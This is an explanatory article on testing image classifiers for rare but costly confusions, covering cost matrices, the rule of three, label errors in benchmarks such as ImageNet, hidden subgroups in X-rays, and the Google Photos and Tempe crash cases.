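# Testing image classifiers for rare but catastrophic confusions

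## Rare and costly confusions in image classification

An image classifier is a program that assigns each picture one label from a fixed list, such as "rabbit", "squirrel" or "fox". Companies use classifiers to sort photo collections, inspect parts on a production line and help vehicles recognise what is in front of them. Most mistakes do little harm. But a classifier that is right on nearly every picture can still mislabel a few that any person would find easy, in a way that has serious consequences for its user. These errors are too rare to change average accuracy much and too harmful to leave for customers to find, so looking for them takes a different kind of test from measuring overall accuracy.

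### What a classifier does and how developers score it

A digital picture is a grid of numbers, usually three for each point, which give the amounts of red, green and blue. The classifier uses these numbers to compute one score for each class on its list. The scores normally add up to 1, and the class with the highest score becomes the label. Engineers often treat the highest score as the classifier's confidence, and they can make the system abstain (give no label) when that score is too low.

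Developers collect pictures, pay people to label them, and run a procedure that adjusts the classifier's internal numbers, often many millions of them, until its labels mostly agree with the human ones. This procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the rules that turn pixels into scores. The pictures it uses are called the training set. Developers then run the finished classifier on other pictures they held back, called the test set. Accuracy is the share of the test set that the classifier labels correctly.

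Accuracy counts every error the same, whereas a confusion matrix separates errors by type. It has a row for each true class and a column for each predicted class, and each cell holds the number of test images with that combination. Dividing the count for a wrong class by its row total gives a confusion rate, the share of images of the true class that the classifier assigns to that wrong class. The rate at which it mistakes rabbits for squirrels can differ greatly from the rate at which it mistakes squirrels for rabbits. A cost matrix has the same rows and columns, but its cells hold how bad each outcome is for the user. These values depend on what the classifier is used for and cannot be derived from image data.

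In an invented example, a pest-control camera springs a trap on any animal it labels a squirrel, and it must never trap a rabbit. Its developers test two classifiers on 1,000 photos of rabbits and 1,000 of squirrels. Classifier A's only errors are labeling 20 squirrels as rabbits, and classifier B's only errors are labeling 20 rabbits as squirrels, so both are 99% accurate. If sparing a squirrel counts as a loss of 1 unit and trapping a rabbit as a loss of 10,000, A's errors add up to a loss of 20 units and B's to 200,000.

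To calculate the average cost per image in use, multiply the true class's share of images by the confusion rate and the cost for each pair of true class and wrong label, then add up the results. This works less well for a user who says a rabbit must never be trapped. Any finite cost for a trapped rabbit implies that enough correctly trapped squirrels would make up for it, which this user denies. A limit on how often the classifier labels rabbits as squirrels, whatever its accuracy elsewhere, is closer to what this user means.

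### Three conditions

A rare catastrophic confusion is an error in which a classifier mistakes one particular class for another particular class. The error must seldom occur, be plainly wrong to a human, and have unacceptable consequences.

Developers will notice a common confusion during testing. If a camera labels one rabbit in five as a squirrel, it will mislabel about 200 of the 1,000 rabbit photos in the test set. Its classifier is simply a poor one, and the usual remedies apply, such as more data or a larger model.

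Sometimes people cannot tell what an image shows either. Three people looking at a brown shape at the far end of a garden, at dusk and behind wet grass, may well give three different answers. There is then no correct label for training or testing the classifier. A better lens might help, or a rule for when the classifier should abstain. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest in which models had to tell birds from bicycles, and counted a picture as unambiguous only if all the human labellers agreed on it.

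Some rare errors are obvious and hardly matter. BBC's *Google apologises for Photos app's racist blunder* mentions that Google's photo app was tagging dogs as horses in May 2015. Anyone can see the tag is wrong, and the dog's owner can remove it. Developers may reasonably rely on average accuracy to account for errors like this.

Brown and colleagues similarly distinguished good expected performance from egregious errors in the worst case. Their example of a catastrophic error is a self-driving car whose vision system reports with confidence that nobody is in front of it when somebody is. They also pointed out that the systems of the time often gave high scores to blatant errors, so trusting only the high scores did not remove the danger. In their contest, attackers search for any picture that breaks the model, whereas nobody is trying to make the garden camera mistake a rabbit for a squirrel.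 The camera's developers have to worry about its deployment distribution, meaning the images the classifier will receive in use and how often it will receive them.

### Scarce in training, seldom met in use

A kind of image can be rare in the training set or rare in use. The two often go together, since developers tend to collect training images in settings similar to those where the system will run. Rarity in training tends to raise the confusion rate for that kind of image because the classifier had few examples to learn from, while rarity in use does not change that rate but keeps the number of failures down.

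A kind of image can easily be scarce in training but common in use, or the reverse. Night-time rabbits are an example of the first if developers photograph rabbits only by day for a camera that runs all night. Failures then accumulate quickly, and owners complain in the first week. If developers instead buy 5,000 studio portraits of white rabbits, they have plenty of training pictures of something that hardly any garden contains, but this does little harm beyond the wasted money. Images that are scarce in both training and use are more troublesome, because the classifier has a high error rate on them but few occasions to make those errors.

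A subgroup consists of the images in a class that share describable conditions, such as viewpoint, background or colour. A hard case is a subgroup that is scarce in the training data and has a high confusion rate.

The invented camera's classifier has difficulty with one pose, a rabbit crouching with its ears flat, seen from behind. The camera is installed in a great many gardens and takes 10 million pictures of rabbits a year, of which one in 1,000 shows this pose. The classifier labels 5% of those as squirrels, compared with one in a million of all other rabbit pictures. The developers drew their training and test photos from the same mix, so the pose is just as rare there.

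| Pictures of rabbits | Taken per year | Confusion rate, rabbit to squirrel | Failures per year | In the training set | In the test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crouched, ears flat, from behind | 10,000 | 5% | 500 | about 10 | about 1 |
| All others | 9,990,000 | 0.0001% | about 10 | about 9,990 | about 999 |
| Total | 10,000,000 | about 0.005% | about 510 | 10,000 | 1,000 |

The hard case makes up a thousandth of the pictures and 98% of the failures. Assuming that each failure is a different rabbit, halving the confusion rate on the hard case would spare 250 rabbits a year, while halving it everywhere else would spare about 5. Over all rabbits, the confusion happens about once in 20,000 pictures because the pose in the hard case is rare. In pictures of that pose, it happens once in 20.

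### Google Photos, 2015

In May 2015, Google released its Photos app, which sorts a user's photos into folders by what they show. That June, Jacky Alciné, a 22-year-old software engineer in Brooklyn, noticed a folder named "gorillas" that contained more than 80 photos of a friend, who is Black, at a concert, according to The New York Times' *Who Is Making Sure the A.I. Machines Aren't Racist?* (2021). The rest of the app seemed to work well. A screenshot showing the folder also showed albums of airplanes, skyscrapers, bikes and cars, according to CBS News' *Google apologizes for mis-tagging photos of African Americans*. Yonatan Zunger, a Google executive, told Alciné that the error had been high on his list of "bugs you 'never' want to see happen", according to the BBC.

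Two of the conditions clearly hold. Anyone can see that a photo of a person at a concert doesn't show an ape. The error also repeated an insult with centuries of racist use, and Google evidently considered it very harmful, since it stopped using the label altogether. WIRED's *When It Comes to Gorillas, Google Photos Remains Blind* (2018) describes a test with 40,000 pictures in which searches for "gorilla", "chimp", "chimpanzee" and "monkey" found nothing. The New York Times' *Google's Photo App Still Can't Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple's* (2023) describes a repeat of the test with a smaller collection, which again found no gorillas. A Google spokesman told the reporters that the benefit of such labels "does not outweigh the risk of harm". In terms of the cost matrix, Google accepted a minor error on every photo of a gorilla to rule out a serious one on photos of people.

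This case is a less clear example of rarity, though a shortage of relevant training examples is plausible. Two former Google employees told The New York Times in 2023 that the training collection had too few photos of Black people, and that too few employees had tried the feature before its release. In 2015, NDTV quoted a more technical explanation from Zunger, who cited obscured faces and the different contrast processing needed for different skin tones and lighting. Both explanations may be true, but neither includes a count.

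Photos of Black people are common in actual use, but none of these accounts includes the share that got the wrong label. The 80 photos suggest a high rate within some narrow subgroup, but they show one person at one event, so they are much weaker evidence than 80 errors on 80 different people would be. The confusion may have been very rare across all photos of people and come to light only because the service was so large. It had 500 million users in 2018, according to WIRED. Margaret Mitchell, a researcher who joined Google after the incident and worked with the Photos team, told The New York Times that at Google's scale even a glitch that affects one user in a billion will surface.

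Google's Nest home-security camera later made a similar error, mistaking some Black people for animals. This time Google found the problem in internal testing, and a person familiar with the incident told the newspaper that the company fixed it before customers had the product.

### The Tempe crash, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV controlled by Uber's experimental driving software struck and killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

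The software combined data from cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) and sorted the objects it detected into four classes, which NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* lists as vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist and "other". It never classified the woman as a pedestrian. Radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, and the software classified her as a vehicle. At 5.2 seconds, using lidar data, it changed the label to "other", and at 4.2 seconds it changed it back to vehicle. Between 3.8 and 2.7 seconds, the label alternated between those two. It then changed to bicycle at 2.6 seconds, "other" at 1.5 seconds and bicycle again at 1.2 seconds.

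The changing labels led to harm through the next stage of the software. Whenever the label changed, the system discarded the object's earlier positions, so it had no record of a person moving steadily across the road. It predicted that the object would stay still or travel along the neighbouring lane. It registered a collision course only 1.2 seconds before impact, and a precaution against false alarms then delayed braking for one second.

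The case clearly meets the cost condition, but the definition also requires one particular wrong class, and here there were three. Whether the case was unambiguous depends on who is looking and what they are looking at. Four days after the crash, a police officer drove the same SUV down the same road under the same lighting and could see a colleague with a bicycle from 637 feet away. NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would likely have had time to react. Yet in the recordings from the vehicle's forward cameras, the woman becomes visible only about 2 seconds before the impact, starting with her shoes. The condition concerns the input that the classifier receives. The recorded labels came from radar and lidar, and for most of the sequence there was no clear picture to show human labellers.

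The NTSB gives no confusion rate. Uber's fleet had driven that route about 50,000 times, and its operators met people crossing outside crosswalks "routinely" according to one passage of the accident report and "occasionally" according to another. A person wheeling a bicycle across at night is presumably less common, but the investigators don't count those cases either. They attribute the failure more to the software's design, which made no allowance for pedestrians who cross in the middle of a block, than to scarce data.

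The scene was also within the operational design domain, the stated set of conditions under which a system is meant to work. Uber had restricted its tests in Tempe to mapped routes, speeds of up to 45 mph and most kinds of weather, but had set no limit on lighting. The wrong labels alone do not account for the death. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because her phone distracted her throughout the trip, and it listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment among the contributing factors.

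## Why a standard test set does not show the confusion

The developers of the hypothetical pest-control camera hold back 1,000 photos of rabbits for testing. Their classifier labels about one rabbit photo in 20,000 as a squirrel, so they can expect about 0.05 errors in the test, and 95% of such tests will contain none. The camera will therefore normally pass the test with no errors, even though it makes about 510 of them a year. The test is still useful, because a very bad classifier would seldom pass.

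### What a clean test rules out

Suppose the true confusion rate is p. Each rabbit photo then passes with probability 1 − p, and if the photos are independent of one another, all n of them pass with probability (1 − p)^n. The higher the rate, the smaller this probability. At some value of p it falls to 5%, and with any higher rate a clean test would be a stroke of luck that happens less than one time in twenty. Statisticians call this value the 95% upper limit. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives

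p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

When n is large, the limit is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small. Drug-safety specialists call this the rule of three.

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) derives the general form, 1 − α^(1/n), where the user chooses the error probability α. In the paper's example, up to 31% of patients on a cancer drug permanently lose some hearing, and doctors want to know whether an additional treatment helps. If seven patients receive it and none of them loses hearing, the doctors can say with 90% confidence that the rate is below 31%. The paper warns against assuming a treatment is harmless because a few patients came to no harm.

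For 1,000 clean rabbit photos, the limit is 0.3%. At that rate, the camera would fail on 30,000 of its 10 million rabbit pictures a year, nearly 60 times the true number. The developers cannot rule out a rate of 0.3%, but they also cannot treat it as an estimate, because the test would very probably have come out clean at a rate of zero, at the true rate, or at several times the true rate. To lower the limit to one in a million, they need about 3 million clean photos, and a camera with exactly that rate would still make ten such errors a year.

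The same formula works for part of a test. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a paper on drug safety, applies the rule of three to subgroups of patients, such as those of one age or gender. The camera's test set contains about one photo of the hard case, the crouching rabbit seen from behind. With n = 1 the limit is 95%, so we learn almost nothing about this pose from a clean result.

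*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) reports the same problem with programs that had learned to keep a simulated human body standing. A typical program fell once in 110,000 attempts. To have a 95% chance of seeing a fall, a tester would need more than 300,000 random attempts, more than the program had needed for training. The researchers also compared 50 versions of such a program, saved at different points in training. In the random tests, 36 of them never fell, so the results gave no reason to prefer one of these over another. Developers have the same problem when they choose between two classifiers and neither one made the catastrophic confusion in testing.

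### What accuracy and the confusion matrix leave out

If the developers fixed the hard case completely, the share of rabbit pictures that the classifier gets right would rise by 0.005 percentage points. In their test, one more or one fewer correct photo changes the measured share by 0.1 points, so accuracy cannot show an improvement this small, or its loss in the next version.

Accuracy also depends on the mix of classes in the test set. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) describes a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. Its accuracy is 94% on a test set of 900 cats and 100 dogs, but 86% on one of 100 cats and 900 dogs. With about three dogs to every four cats, roughly the ratio in Germany, it is 90.7%. Wiesbrock concludes that a test set should contain every important kind of input in proportion to how often it occurs in the operational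 design domain.

This is right for measuring an average, but it also means that only one photo in a thousand shows a crouching rabbit. Wiesbrock thinks that a single counterexample does not show that a system is defective, and that users may well be satisfied with one misclassification in 10,000 cases. The camera would meet that standard if it misclassified one photo in 20,000, but it would still be unacceptable to an owner who must never trap a rabbit.

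A confusion matrix separates rabbit-to-squirrel errors from the rest, but people mostly use it to find the most common errors. In *Intervening in Black Box*, Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2025) counted the misclassified validation images for each pair of classes and selected the most frequent pairs for correction. That suited their purpose, which was partly to raise accuracy. In the camera's matrix, however, the cell for rabbits labelled as squirrels will usually contain a zero. If it contains a one, the confusion ranks level with every other confusion that happened once.

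The problem is worse when there are many classes. ImageNet, a photo collection long used to compare classifiers, has 1,000 classes. Its validation set, which usually serves as the test set, has 50,000 images, or 50 per class. If a classifier never mistakes any of one class's 50 images for a particular other class, the 95% upper limit on the rate of that confusion is about 5.8%, or one image in 17. If it makes the mistake once, the data are compatible with a rate anywhere from about 0.05% to 10.6%.

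ImageNet's 1,000 classes form 999,000 ordered pairs of a true class and a wrong one. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) tested ten models in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, and the best one agreed with the original label on 91% of the 48,114 images that show any ImageNet class. Its 4,200 or so disagreements can fill at most that many cells of the confusion matrix, so more than 99.5% of the pairs have a count of zero. Some of those confusions may be practically impossible, while others may happen once in a hundred images, but the matrix shows zero for both.

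The 5.8% limit also holds only for a pair that the developer picked before the test. To make a single statement about all 999,000 pairs, the developer has to allow for the many chances of being wrong. The simplest correction divides the 5% chance of error equally among the pairs, which raises the limit for each empty cell to about 29%.

### Wrong labels in test sets

All of this assumes that testers notice every failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who assess medical treatments, advises them to ask how thoroughly a study looked for harm before drawing conclusions from a count of zero. In an image test, the thoroughness depends on the labels, because the test program counts a failure whenever the classifier's output differs from the label someone gave the photo. If a labeller has mistaken a crouching rabbit for a squirrel and the classifier does the same, the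 program counts a success. It can also count a correct answer as a failure, for example when the classifier recognises a squirrel that was labelled "rabbit".

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for wrong labels in ten widely used test sets. They used trained models to flag examples with improbable labels, then showed each flagged example (or, for the largest sets, a random sample of them) to five online workers. They counted a label as wrong if fewer than three of the five workers agreed with it. On average, at least 3.3% of the labels in a test set were wrong, and the rate varied widely among the six image sets.

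| Test set | Contents | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | Small photos in 10 classes | 0.54% |
| Caltech-256 | Photos of objects | 1.54% |
| ImageNet | Photos in 1,000 classes | 5.83% |
| CIFAR-100 | Small photos in 100 classes | 5.85% |
| QuickDraw | Quick sketches | 10.12% |

Even in MNIST, the cleanest of these sets, wrong labels are about 30 times as common as the camera's rabbit-to-squirrel errors.

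The ImageNet figure is a minimum because the workers saw only the 5,440 images that the model had flagged. They rejected the label on 2,916 of them. Later audits found more errors. Volkov and colleagues trained seven annotators to relabel every validation image from scratch, under rules that were revised repeatedly. They found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong. A third of the images show objects from several classes, and 3.8% show nothing from any of the 1,000 classes.

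*Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) used the same annotations, excluded the uncertain images and got 11.1%. An older relabelling, in which people accepted or rejected classes that models had proposed, gave 15.7%. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024), a comparison of earlier audits, mentions an estimate of about 20%. Different rules about what counts as wrong presumably explain some of the spread. But Guo's two relabellings agree on whether the original label is right for only 86% of the images, so nobody has an agreed set of correct labels for counting errors as rare as the camera's.

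Photos of wild animals are mislabelled too. In *Bugs in the Data*, Luccioni and Rolnick (2022) checked ImageNet's 13,450 validation images of wild animals with expert ecologists. They found that 12% had the wrong label, and in some classes more than 90% did. A developer who used such photos to look for confusions between similar species would find many apparent confusions that were really labelling mistakes.

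Wrong labels are especially common among the images that classifiers get wrong, which is where testers look for rare errors. Guo ran 66 classifiers on ImageNet's validation images and found 1,892 images that all of them got wrong. The annotators had reached a decision on 1,833 of these, and 61% of those had a wrong label. Another 26% had a correct label but showed several labelled objects. Only 11%, or 204 images, showed a single, correctly labelled object that every classifier misidentified.

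A better classifier gets more of the correctly labelled images right, but it still "fails" on the images with wrong labels. One fairly ordinary classifier got about a quarter of the set wrong, and Guo found that 28% of those images had wrong labels. CIFAR-10 has far fewer wrong labels, 0.8% by Guo's count, but the best classifiers hardly ever miss a correctly labelled image there. One of the strictest selections left 13 images, and 7 of those had wrong labels. If a classifier's only remaining errors are rare ones, its apparent failures will therefore be largely label errors.

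### Gaps that training and test data share

Developers usually collect photos and split them at random into a training set and a test set, so crouching rabbits are equally scarce in both. If the developers photographed rabbits only by day, neither set contains any at night. Adding more daytime photos lowers the 95% limit for rabbits by day but gives no information about rabbits at night.

The training and test sets can also contain the same labelling mistakes. Northcutt and colleagues compared models on the ImageNet and CIFAR-10 test images whose labels they had corrected. On these images, larger models scored higher than smaller ones against the original, wrong labels, but lower against the corrected ones. The larger models had apparently learned systematic labelling mistakes from the training data, which raised their scores because the test labels contained the same mistakes. If the camera's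 labellers tend to take a crouching rabbit for a squirrel, a classifier can learn to do the same and be marked correct when it repeats the mistake on the test set.

New photos do not necessarily help if their collectors keep the old list of classes. Volkov and colleagues examined six newer test sets built on ImageNet's classes and estimated their label errors from images on which two strong models agreed with each other but not with the label. The estimated error rates were 1.7 to 5.8 times those for the same classes in ImageNet.

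Even a test set with no such gaps goes out of date when the deployment distribution changes. Suppose the company starts mounting its cameras lower, and one rabbit picture in ten now shows the crouching pose instead of one in a thousand. The same classifier still gets 5% of these pictures wrong, so its overall confusion rate is now 0.5%, or 50,000 failures a year. This is well above the 0.3% upper limit from the clean test, because that limit applied to the old mix of pictures.

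Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, studied a system that detects cars with lidar and rejects detections whose uncertainty is above a threshold. Developers choose the threshold to keep the share of wrong detections among the accepted ones below a limit. The statistical guarantee holds only for data distributed like the data used to choose the threshold. Patel and Jung chose thresholds under one condition and applied them unchanged under another. With some thresholds, the share of wrong detections exceeded the limit after a move from near to far distance or from clear weather to rain. In rain, a standard measure of how well the uncertainty score separates right from wrong detections did not get worse, so a developer who watched only that measure would have had no warning.

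They obtained these results by treating each frame of a recording as an independent test, which they say is incorrect because neighbouring frames show nearly the same scene. When they counted whole recordings instead, the failures after a change of condition were no longer statistically established. But the two public driving datasets they used, KITTI and nuScenes, each had too few recordings to show that any of the target limits was met.

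The same goes for photos of rabbits. If the camera's 1,000 test photos show 50 rabbits in bursts of 20, and the photos in a burst nearly always pass or fail together, the developers have done about 50 independent tests. Their limit is then 5.8%, not 0.3%.

### The cost of collecting more photos

Developers should sometimes respond by collecting more data. Suppose, in the invented example, that one judgement by an online worker costs 5 cents and each photo gets five judgements, as in the check by Northcutt and colleagues.

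| Confusion rate to rule out | Clean rabbit photos needed | Cost of labels | Failures a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | $750 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | $7,500 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | $75,000 | 100 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | $750,000 | 10 |

At three seconds per judgement, the test in the last row takes 12,500 hours, or about seven years for one person. A large manufacturer could pay for that, and almost anyone could afford the first two rows. Random testing is therefore affordable when the tolerable rate is around one in 10,000 or when there is only one class to protect. The same 3 million photos would also cover rabbits labelled as foxes or as anything else. But testing all 1,000 ImageNet classes this way would require 3 billion photos and cost $750 million.

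Labeling takes almost no work when the setting determines the label. If the developers point the camera at a fenced run that contains only rabbits, every picture with an animal in it shows a rabbit, and every output of "squirrel" is a failure. But rabbits in a run may crouch less often than rabbits in a garden, or crouch against bare ground instead of grass, so the limit would apply only to rabbits in runs.

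Even a classifier that beats the target can fail a test this large. One that fails once in 3 million photos, a third of the target rate in the last row, has only a 37% chance of classifying 3 million photos without a failure. After one failure, the developers need about 4.7 million photos in total to reach the same limit. If their labels are as accurate as MNIST's, about 4,500 of the 3 million will be wrong, so they will have to check apparent failures by hand before deciding whether the classifier passed.

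Checking labels also takes a lot of work. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) reports how many labels people must check to certify a score to within a chosen margin of error. The test used CIFAR-10N, a version of CIFAR-10 with error-prone human labels, and one of the scores was the precision on the three worst classes. The most efficient method needed 3,850 checks in the median run, another needed 6,550, and two others had not reached the target after 10,000.

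Requirements for safety-critical data don't always tie the number of images to a failure rate. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives an example of a requirement that a fully annotated dataset would meet with 11,000 images but not with 9,000. If developers tested a classifier on 11,000 independent images of a single class and found no failures, they could put the upper limit on its failure rate for that class at about one in 3,700. If the same number of images were spread evenly over ten classes, the limit for each class would be about one in 370. Whether either limit is low enough depends on how much harm the error would do, which a minimum image count doesn't take into account.

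For some systems, no realistic amount of standard testing is enough. Uesato and colleagues imagine a car company for which one accident that is the car's fault outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles of faultless driving. The company would have to drive at least 100 million test miles without such an accident to be reasonably confident in the car, and about 300 million to reach 95% confidence by the rule of three. Uesato and colleagues instead chose difficult test situations on purpose and corrected the estimate for that choice, a method called importance sampling.

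Finding a failure takes far fewer photos than ruling one out, and fewer still if the tester knows which kinds of photos are likely to cause it. The camera's developers need about 59,000 random photos of rabbits for a 95% chance of seeing the confusion at least once, but only 59 if the rabbits are all in the crouching pose.

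## Scarce cases in training data, and how to locate them in existing images

Fifty-nine photos are enough only if developers already suspect the crouching pose. Until then, it is one of countless poses, backgrounds and fur colours they could test. Knowing how training handles scarce photos narrows the choice a little, and several research groups have built methods that search existing images for cases developers would still miss.

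### How training treats ten photos among 10,000

Training reduces a penalty called the loss. A common loss is the negative natural logarithm of the score the classifier gives the correct class, so a score of 0.99 gives a loss of about 0.01 and a score of 0.05 gives a loss of about 3. The training procedure repeatedly adjusts the network's internal numbers by small amounts in the direction that lowers the average loss.

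Suppose the camera's classifier only has to choose between rabbit and squirrel. Before training, it gives both a score of about 0.5, so every photo has a loss of about 0.69, and the ten photos of crouching rabbits account for a thousandth of the loss on rabbits. The early adjustments therefore mainly reduce the loss on the other 9,990 rabbit photos. Long ears and the lack of a bushy tail each distinguish nearly all of those from squirrels. Grass may too, if the rabbits in the photos sit on lawns and the squirrels on fences.

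Grass is then a shortcut, a cue that correlates with the label in the training photos but has nothing to do with what makes the label right. Ears are a good cue, but they are hard to see from behind when a rabbit crouches and flattens them, and a clump of dry grass next to the rabbit can look like a bushy tail.

Now suppose the correct class gets a score of 0.99 on the ordinary rabbits and 0.05 on the ten hard ones. The hard photos make up 23% of the remaining loss, so further training still acts on them. But the average loss has already dropped from 0.69 to 0.013, and getting all ten perfectly right would only lower it to 0.010. If developers stop here, the classifier still gets the hard photos wrong. If they continue, the network may learn a feature that crouching rabbits share, such as the curve of the back. It may instead fit incidental details of the ten photos, which would correct those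 ten but help little with new photos of crouching rabbits.

In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) describe shortcuts they noticed while looking through tens of thousands of photos. Classifiers associated snow with shovels and feeders with hummingbirds. One classifier labelled a candle as a jack-o'-lantern with 99.94% confidence, although the photo contained no pumpkin.

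### Small disjuncts and the long tail

The problem is easier to inspect in programs that learn explicit rules, such as "if it has long ears, it is a rabbit". A class usually needs several alternative rules, called disjuncts, and a small disjunct covers few training examples. Weiss's *Mining with Rarity* cites a study of 30 real datasets in which the vast majority of errors fell under the smaller disjuncts.

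One reason is that a program cannot easily distinguish a rare case from a chance pattern. With two equally common classes, a rule has to cover at least seven training examples to be statistically significant at the 99% level. Deleting every small disjunct (a rule that covers few training examples) raised the overall error rate, so it is not a solution. Wrong labels make rare cases even harder to learn. In an illustration by Weiss, two wrong labels are enough to stop a program from learning a rare case, while four make no difference to a common one.

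In *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, Feldman (2019) treats each class as a mixture of subpopulations, a few common and many rare (the "long tail"). A training set of n examples will contain just one example of many of the rare subpopulations. Some of these make up around 1/n of all data and are likely to turn up again, while others are outliers that hardly ever will. Because a single example does not show which kind it belongs to, the learner has to memorise both kinds, along with some wrong labels, to do well on average.

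Memorisation here means the probability that the trained classifier gets a training example right, minus the same probability when that example is left out of training. Feldman considers a case with 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 examples, where the i-th most common subpopulation has a frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the examples are then the only one from their subpopulation, and a learner that does not fit them well loses about 7 percentage points of accuracy.

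In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) trained 2,000 networks on ImageNet, each on a random 70% of the training images, and compared the networks that had seen a given image with those that had not. For about 32% of the training images, having seen the image raised the chance of classifying it correctly by at least 30 percentage points. For 1,462 test images, having seen at least one memorised training image raised the chance of classifying the test image correctly by at least 15 points. For 1,298 of these test images, only one training image had such an effect. In most cases the two images looked alike.

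So a few more photos of crouching rabbits may well help the camera more than thousands of upright ones. But the memorised images included both unusual examples and mislabelled ones, and the theory is about average error. Under this theory, memorising a photo from an extremely rare subpopulation has no significant benefit, however harmful an error there would be. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) also says it is unclear how far such theoretical settings apply to typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025), however, suggests that memorisation can also help a network with new combinations of rare features.

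### Hidden subgroups in X-rays

In medicine, a subgroup that nobody has labelled can contain the patients who most need a correct diagnosis. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examines a chest X-ray classifier whose tasks included detecting a collapsed lung. The usual treatment is a chest drain, a tube visible on the X-ray. A radiologist who reviewed the missed cases noticed that many had no drain.

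The table gives results for this classifier and two others. AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a random positive image above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Condition | Subgroup | Share of cases | Measure | All cases | Subgroup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung | With chest drain | 80% | AUC | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Collapsed lung | Without chest drain | 20% | AUC | 0.87 | 0.77 |
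| Hip fracture | Subtle fracture | 6% | Share detected | 98.1% | 90.0% |
| Hip fracture | Cervical fracture | 13% | Share detected | 98.1% | 91.1% |
| Abnormal limb X-ray | Hardware | 11% | AUC | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| Abnormal limb X-ray | Degenerative joint disease | 43% | AUC | 0.91 | 0.76 |

When the classifier reported a collapsed lung, it was right 90% of the time for patients with chest drains, who were already being treated, and 60% of the time for those without. It therefore did worse on the patients at greater risk, because an untreated collapsed lung can kill, while a treated one is usually benign.

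*Slicing Through Bias* (2024) supports the explanation that the drain is a shortcut. In two X-ray collections, a classifier's score for a collapsed lung was consistently higher when a drain was visible, whether or not the patient had the condition.

The exact numbers are less certain because the chest X-ray labels came from radiologists' written reports, and some positive labels belong to images taken after treatment, according to *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026). This may make the classifier look more accurate than it is for patients with drains, because a classifier that relies on the drain will agree with the label even if the lung has recovered.

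The limb X-rays show that factors other than scarcity also matter. Images with hardware were uncommon but easy to recognise. Degenerative joint disease was much more common, but its signs are subtle, and only 60% of such cases were originally labelled abnormal.

### What extra weight can do

Developers who know about the ten photos of crouching rabbits can make them count for more in training. Reweighting multiplies the loss on these photos, and oversampling adds copies of them to the training set, which has much the same effect. With a weight of 100, the ten photos would initially account for 9% of the loss on rabbits instead of 0.1%.

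Oversampling, or repeating the rare photos in training, gets the network to fit them sooner, but it can still do so by memorising them. If ten photos show three rabbits on two lawns, a thousand copies show the same three rabbits on the same two lawns. Weiss objects that oversampling adds no new data and may lead to overfitting, where a classifier fits its training examples at the expense of new ones. Some of the studies he cites found plain oversampling ineffective, though one on artificial data found it effective.

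*Background Splitting* (Mullapudi, 2021) reports that the best methods for unbalanced data did not produce accurate networks when the categories of interest were extremely rare. The paper instead uses the output of an existing classifier to divide the background, or "everything else" category, into many groups of visually similar images, and trains the network to recognize those groups too. With 98.3% of the images in the background, this scored 8.3 points higher than the methods for unbalanced data on a standard measure of precision. The experiments tested only categories that were rare as a whole, so the results may not hold for a scarce pose within a common category.

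Cost-sensitive training weights errors by their severity. Developers can also leave the training unchanged and apply those weights to the trained classifier's scores. In the camera example, trapping a rabbit is 10,000 times as bad as sparing a squirrel, so the trap should spring only if the probability of a squirrel is above 0.9999. A threshold that high would spare many rabbits, but also a great many squirrels. Unlike reweighting hard photos, this method doesn't require a list of them.

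But the threshold is only as reliable as the scores. The candle's wrong label scored 0.9994, which is uncomfortably close to the limit for such an obvious error. Weiss adds that the costs of errors are seldom known.

### Keeping what the classifier gets wrong

The most direct way to find rare cases is to run the classifier on a large collection of labelled photos and keep those it misclassifies. Hendrycks and colleagues used this method to build ImageNet-A, a test set of 7,500 unaltered photos. They chose 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes so that any confusion among them would be egregious. They argued that mistaking a Persian cat for a candle is better evidence of a classifier's faults than mixing up Norwich and Norfolk terriers.

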